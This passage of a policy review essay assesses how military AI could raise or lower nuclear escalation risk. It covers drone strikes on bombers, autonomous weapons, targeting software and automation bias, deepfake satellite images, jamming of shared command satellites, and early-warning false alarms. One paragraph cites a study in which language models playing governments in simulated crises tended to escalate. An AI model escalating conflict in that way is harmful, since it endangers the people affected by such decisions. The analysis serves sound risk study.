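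AI probably played only a small part in the attack. Pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, watching live video. When the signal lagged, an open-source autopilot, ArduPilot, kept the drones stable, a task that needs no machine learning. Kateryna Bondar, in CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, thinks AI probably helped with targeting. Ukrainian planners reportedly used old Soviet bombers in a museum to train software to recognise weak points such as fuel tanks. She acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strikes, and Borsari found no direct evidence that AI guided the drones in their final dive. He credits the attack's success to planning, creativity and deception.

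The attack supports Verbruggen's claim that precise conventional weapons, including those of states without nuclear weapons, can threaten nuclear forces. It provides little evidence about AI's role in detection, because the bombers stood in the open on well-known airfields. It also did not come close to disarming Russia, which still had most of its bombers and all its missile submarines and land-based missiles. Bondar suggests protecting such aircraft with measures such as stronger hangars and jamming equipment, which would help whether or not the drones used AI.

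## How AI could speed up a crisis or cause a misreading

AI could make a crisis more dangerous even between states whose missiles are safely hidden. Leaders might have less time to think, or they might misunderstand what the other side is doing. Verbruggen describes four ways this could happen: faster weapons, faster planning, fake images, and attacks on networks and satellites. For the first three, she does not explain how the crisis would become nuclear.

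### Weapons too fast for human operators

Verbruggen begins with air defence, which has long been partly automated. Automatic target recognition compares radar or camera data with a library of known signatures. The American Aegis and Patriot systems have used it for decades because their crews may have only seconds to react. She expects AI to bring further small improvements, mainly in sensors, but not to alter strategic relations.

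Better missile defences could in principle undermine deterrence. If a first strike by State A left State B with two missiles, and A could reliably shoot down two missiles, B would have no deterrent left. Verbruggen doubts this, citing a 2018 news report about an American general who wanted better sensors. Boulanin expected more from machine learning. Progress had been slow because engineers had to collect examples of every target in all weathers and against all backgrounds, but he thought new methods could simplify this work and significantly improve recognition. Both could be right, since a defender that recognises a warhead still has to stop it and needs enough interceptors to do so.

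Verbruggen worries more about autonomous weapons that only other autonomous weapons can counter. Suppose country A's drones choose and attack targets within a second, while country B's wait ten seconds for an operator's approval. B loses its drones before the operator replies, so it drops the approval step. A then has the same reason not to add one, even though both governments might prefer human supervision.

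Verbruggen calls the result a destabilising arms race but doesn't link it to nuclear weapons. Horowitz does, warning that a state that fears being outpaced in a conventional war might authorise its commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons early on. He attributes this risk to speed rather than autonomy, and thinks hypersonic missiles could have the same effect.

Autonomous systems could also start fighting that nobody intended. Scheftelowitsch, in *The state of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of stock market "flash crashes", in which one trading program's sales prompt other programs to sell. The crash of 6 May 2010 briefly cut the value of American shares by an estimated trillion dollars. A five-second halt in trading on a Chicago futures exchange helped to stop it, but two armies at war have no equivalent body that can pause both sides' systems.

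Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 explicitly includes uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI point this out in a June 2025 paper on how non-nuclear military AI affects the risk of nuclear escalation. The doctrine does not require the drones to be autonomous, so it supports Verbruggen's concern about conventional weapons more than her argument about speed.

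### Faster planning and the Gulf War

Verbruggen uses the Gulf War of 1990–91 as her example of how AI can speed up military planning. Moving an army means deciding which units travel on which ships and aircraft, and in what order. A delay to one ship can upset much of the schedule. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) let American planners rework such schedules in hours instead of weeks. Verbruggen reasons that a government that can deploy forces sooner has military options sooner, and that military leaders may then act before civilians have had time to consult and let "cooler heads prevail".

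The Gulf War is poor evidence for that last step. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991. In those five and a half months, the UN Security Council set a deadline for Iraq to withdraw and the US Congress voted on going to war. DART could speed up the scheduling of ships, but not their ocean crossing. Fast planning can even help civilian leaders by letting them ask for several alternatives or put off a decision until they know more.

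Verbruggen's worry is more convincing for targeting, because aircraft and missiles already within range can strike at once. The American Project Maven uses machine learning to find objects of interest in drone video, which used to take many analysts. In Gaza, Israeli forces have used software that suggests targets, including a program called Lavender. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to examine targets independently. If the magazine's account is right, the officers hurried largely because they trusted the program.

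Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Chernavskikh and Palayer treat it as a danger separate from lack of time. They consider software that describes a situation, predicts what will happen next or recommends what to do, and argue that even a description can push a leader towards escalation through what it emphasises. They also think AI is much better at calculating where a missile will land than at judging what an enemy leader intends, which may matter more in a nuclear crisis.

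Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 study in which language models, playing governments in fictional crises, tended to escalate. Those models are now several generations old, and no government had given them command authority. The SIPRI paper rests mostly on scenarios like these, and they call the subject "relatively underexplored". But the paper improves on Verbruggen's argument. She fears that civilians will lose the chance to take part in a decision, and the paper shows how people could take part in every decision and still contribute little judgement of their own.

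### Fake images and public anger

Verbruggen's third route starts with an AI-generated satellite picture, perhaps of missile launchers leaving their base. People believe it and demand retaliation. Networks of automated social media accounts (botnets) make the anger look more widespread than it is, and leaders feel they have to act. She adds that AI would not be the main cause of such a crisis but could make it harder to manage.

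Verbruggen expects fake pictures to fool armed forces as well as the public. That seems less likely where a government has its own satellites and can photograph the place again. Boulanin considers a more direct deception, in which a fake audio or video order persuades a nuclear crew to fire, or to do nothing during an attack. Authentication codes are meant to stop crews from obeying fake orders.

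In July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users make fake satellite images just by zooming in on a place and describing what they wanted to see there. Matt Korda used it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one, as he recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Google said that anyone in doubt could check an image for a digital watermark, but researchers soon disproved this. The company withdrew the tool after a day, following protests from journalists, human rights advocates and analysts, according to Brumfiel's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

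Korda fears that such images could cause panic, confusion and sudden shifts in public opinion, which supports the half of Verbruggen's argument about the public. He does not think they are likely to start wars by themselves or influence military targeting.

Four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, tested that half of Verbruggen's argument in May 2025. A fabricated video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. The video spread much as Verbruggen had feared, but it gave Indian viewers a victory to celebrate rather than a reason to demand retaliation. Much of the other false material that week was old footage or video game clips, which didn't require AI. The fighting ended in a ceasefire, and there is no public evidence that a fake changed either government's decisions.

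*Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russian sources have used AI-generated videos for a similar purpose, to claim Ukrainian territory that Russian forces had not taken. False news of victory could make a crisis worse, for instance by making a compromise look like a betrayal. But Verbruggen describes a different danger, which requires someone who wants to provoke a war. Topychkanov asks who would want to provoke one between nuclear powers. Some participants at his Colombo workshop doubted that terrorists would use AI this way.

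Fakes also make genuine pictures less useful. A government might publish a satellite image to prove that its launchers had not moved, and the other side might dismiss it as AI-made.

### One satellite with two jobs

Verbruggen's fourth route, which begins with cyber attacks and jamming, comes closest to a complete path to nuclear war. She writes that AI lets malicious software adapt to new defences and try out ways into a network, and that it can search a crowded radio spectrum for the best frequency to use. Because these attacks cause no visible destruction, leaders may consider them less provocative than bombs and use them more readily. But an attack on a satellite may be far more provocative than they expect.

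Verbruggen relies here on James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), he warned that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten command systems, including satellites, that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

In the earlier example, one satellite carries orders both to B's army and to its nuclear missile crews. A is losing a conventional war and jams the satellite to stop B's tanks, but the jamming also cuts off the missile crews. B's officers cannot tell whether this was a side effect or preparation for a nuclear strike. If B waits to find out, it may lose its chance to retaliate, so it puts its nuclear forces on alert. A sees the alert and has to decide whether B is about to fire.

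Acton distinguishes three pressures that an attack like this can create. The first is misinterpreted warning, where B wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is coming. The second is crisis instability, where B may understand that A was aiming at the tanks but still fear losing control of its missiles and feel pressed to use them while it can. The third, which he calls the damage-limitation window, affects a state that plans to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they can hit it. If that state is losing the satellites it needs to do this, it may think it has to act soon. A message from A explaining that it only meant to stop the tanks would help with the first pressure but do little about the other two.

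Giving the missile crews their own satellite would remove much of the danger. An attack on that satellite would be more alarming but much less likely, because A would have no conventional reason for it.

In an April 2018 talk summarised in SMA's *Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), Acton said that many satellites used for nuclear command also serve conventional forces and are becoming more vulnerable. Chernavskikh and Palayer note, for example, that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences. An enemy firing only conventional missiles would therefore have a good military reason to blind them.

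Ukrainian drones have struck a Russian strategic early-warning radar, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. An attack on such equipment therefore does not automatically lead to escalation. But this is only a partial test, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia had little reason to see the strike as preparation for a nuclear attack. The same strike by the United States would have been far more alarming.

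None of this requires AI, but AI could make the initial attack easier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. Nuclear command systems may be harder to reach. In 2016 an American system for transmitting nuclear orders still ran on floppy disks, but governments are replacing such equipment with modern digital technology. Boulanin also points out that machine learning can help defenders by detecting previously unknown malicious software.

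### Early warning

Verbruggen's chapter has no analysis of early warning. This is a serious gap, because a false warning of a missile attack is the most direct way for a computer error to cause a nuclear war. Other chapters in the series cover much of what is missing.

Borrie describes three false alarms from the cold war. In November 1979 someone loaded an exercise tape into a computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and the warning system reported a nuclear attack. Operators discovered the mistake by checking the radars separately. On 3 June 1980 NORAD told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm, which was caused by the failure of a computer chip worth less than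 a dollar.

The third is the Petrov case. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported five missiles coming from the United States. Petrov could not confirm or rule out an attack, but he doubted the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had mistaken light reflected off clouds for missile exhaust.

In his chapter for the first volume, Topychkanov explains that Petrov's job was to interpret the data and report to his superiors, who had other sources of warning that did not support the alarm. Popular accounts therefore overstate Petrov's role when they present him, as they often do, as the only person who prevented nuclear war. The situation was still dangerous because Soviet plans called for launching as soon as warning of an attack arrived, which left hardly any time for checking.

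Machine learning could reduce such errors. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, writes in Boulanin's volume that it could help radars distinguish missiles from aircraft and birds. But real attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very good system will be false. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in 100,000, and that a system which never misses an attack gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. Only about one alarm in 100 would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, still only about one in 11 would be real.

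An independent second system helps much more. If it also gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days, both will give one on the same day only once in a million days. When both report an attack, the odds are about ten to one that the attack is real. This is why NORAD's separate radar check was valuable in 1979. If one AI program interpreted the data from both systems, a single error could produce both warnings, so the second would add little evidence.

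Fewer false alarms may also make officers less sceptical of warnings. Petrov distrusted his equipment, and Borrie wonders whether people used to reliable smartphones would do the same. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a program on. They have to use simulations and missile tests, so nobody can be sure how the program would perform in a real attack.

The problem is worse in South Asia, where India and Pakistan are neighbours and would have only a few minutes to assess a warning. Topychkanov thinks immature autonomous surveillance and early-warning systems there carry a high risk of false alarms. Leaders with no time to check an alarm might respond with a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

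Both countries have traditionally kept nuclear warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. This is an important safeguard, because a false alarm then would probably set off hurried preparations before anyone could launch. Saima Aman Sial, a Pakistani analyst, warns in Topychkanov's volume that Pakistan's planned nuclear weapons at sea will end this separation for part of its force, since a submarine has to carry its missiles and warheads together. The safeguard also weakens in a crisis, when governments have the most reason to put warheads on missiles.

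### Whether better information calms a crisis

Several contributors to the series think AI could also make nuclear war less likely. If software sorts sensor data faster, leaders have longer to think. Boulanin expects machine learning to give commanders a better picture of events and possibly more time, and Horowitz sees the same potential benefit.

Whether AI gives leaders more time to decide depends on what their adversary does. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and officers need four to assess the warning, the leader has six minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to one minute, the leader has nine. But if the adversary then deploys a missile that arrives in five minutes, the leader has four, fewer than before AI.

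A government that is certain it can retaliate does not need to rush to launch. Soviet leaders seem to have built their Dead Hand system, which became operational in 1985, partly for this reason. In Borrie's account, if sensors indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communication with the leadership had been lost, the system would pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Knowing this, the leaders would not have to act on an uncertain warning. But they kept the system secret from the United States, so it could not make the Americans more cautious. Borrie also doubts that officers drilled to follow a checklist would be much of a safeguard.

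In his conclusions, Topychkanov names Verbruggen first among the contributors who think AI could both strengthen and weaken strategic stability. This is puzzling because her chapter contains almost nothing about stabilising effects. When he lists AI's positive effects on the next page, he credits Roy, Sial and himself but not her. She does mention that AI could help satellites avoid debris and help machines monitor and repair themselves, which might make a state's command satellites more dependable. But she concludes only that nuclear forces and their satellites become more vulnerable when others can reach them more easily.

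Topychkanov suggests a more cooperative use of AI, to help China, India and Pakistan interpret satellite images of one another's forces correctly. They could perhaps do this under an agreement like the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. A government that could see its neighbour's launchers still in their shelters would have less reason to believe a false alarm or a fake picture. Topychkanov considers such arrangements technically feasible but does not expect the three governments to agree to any soon.
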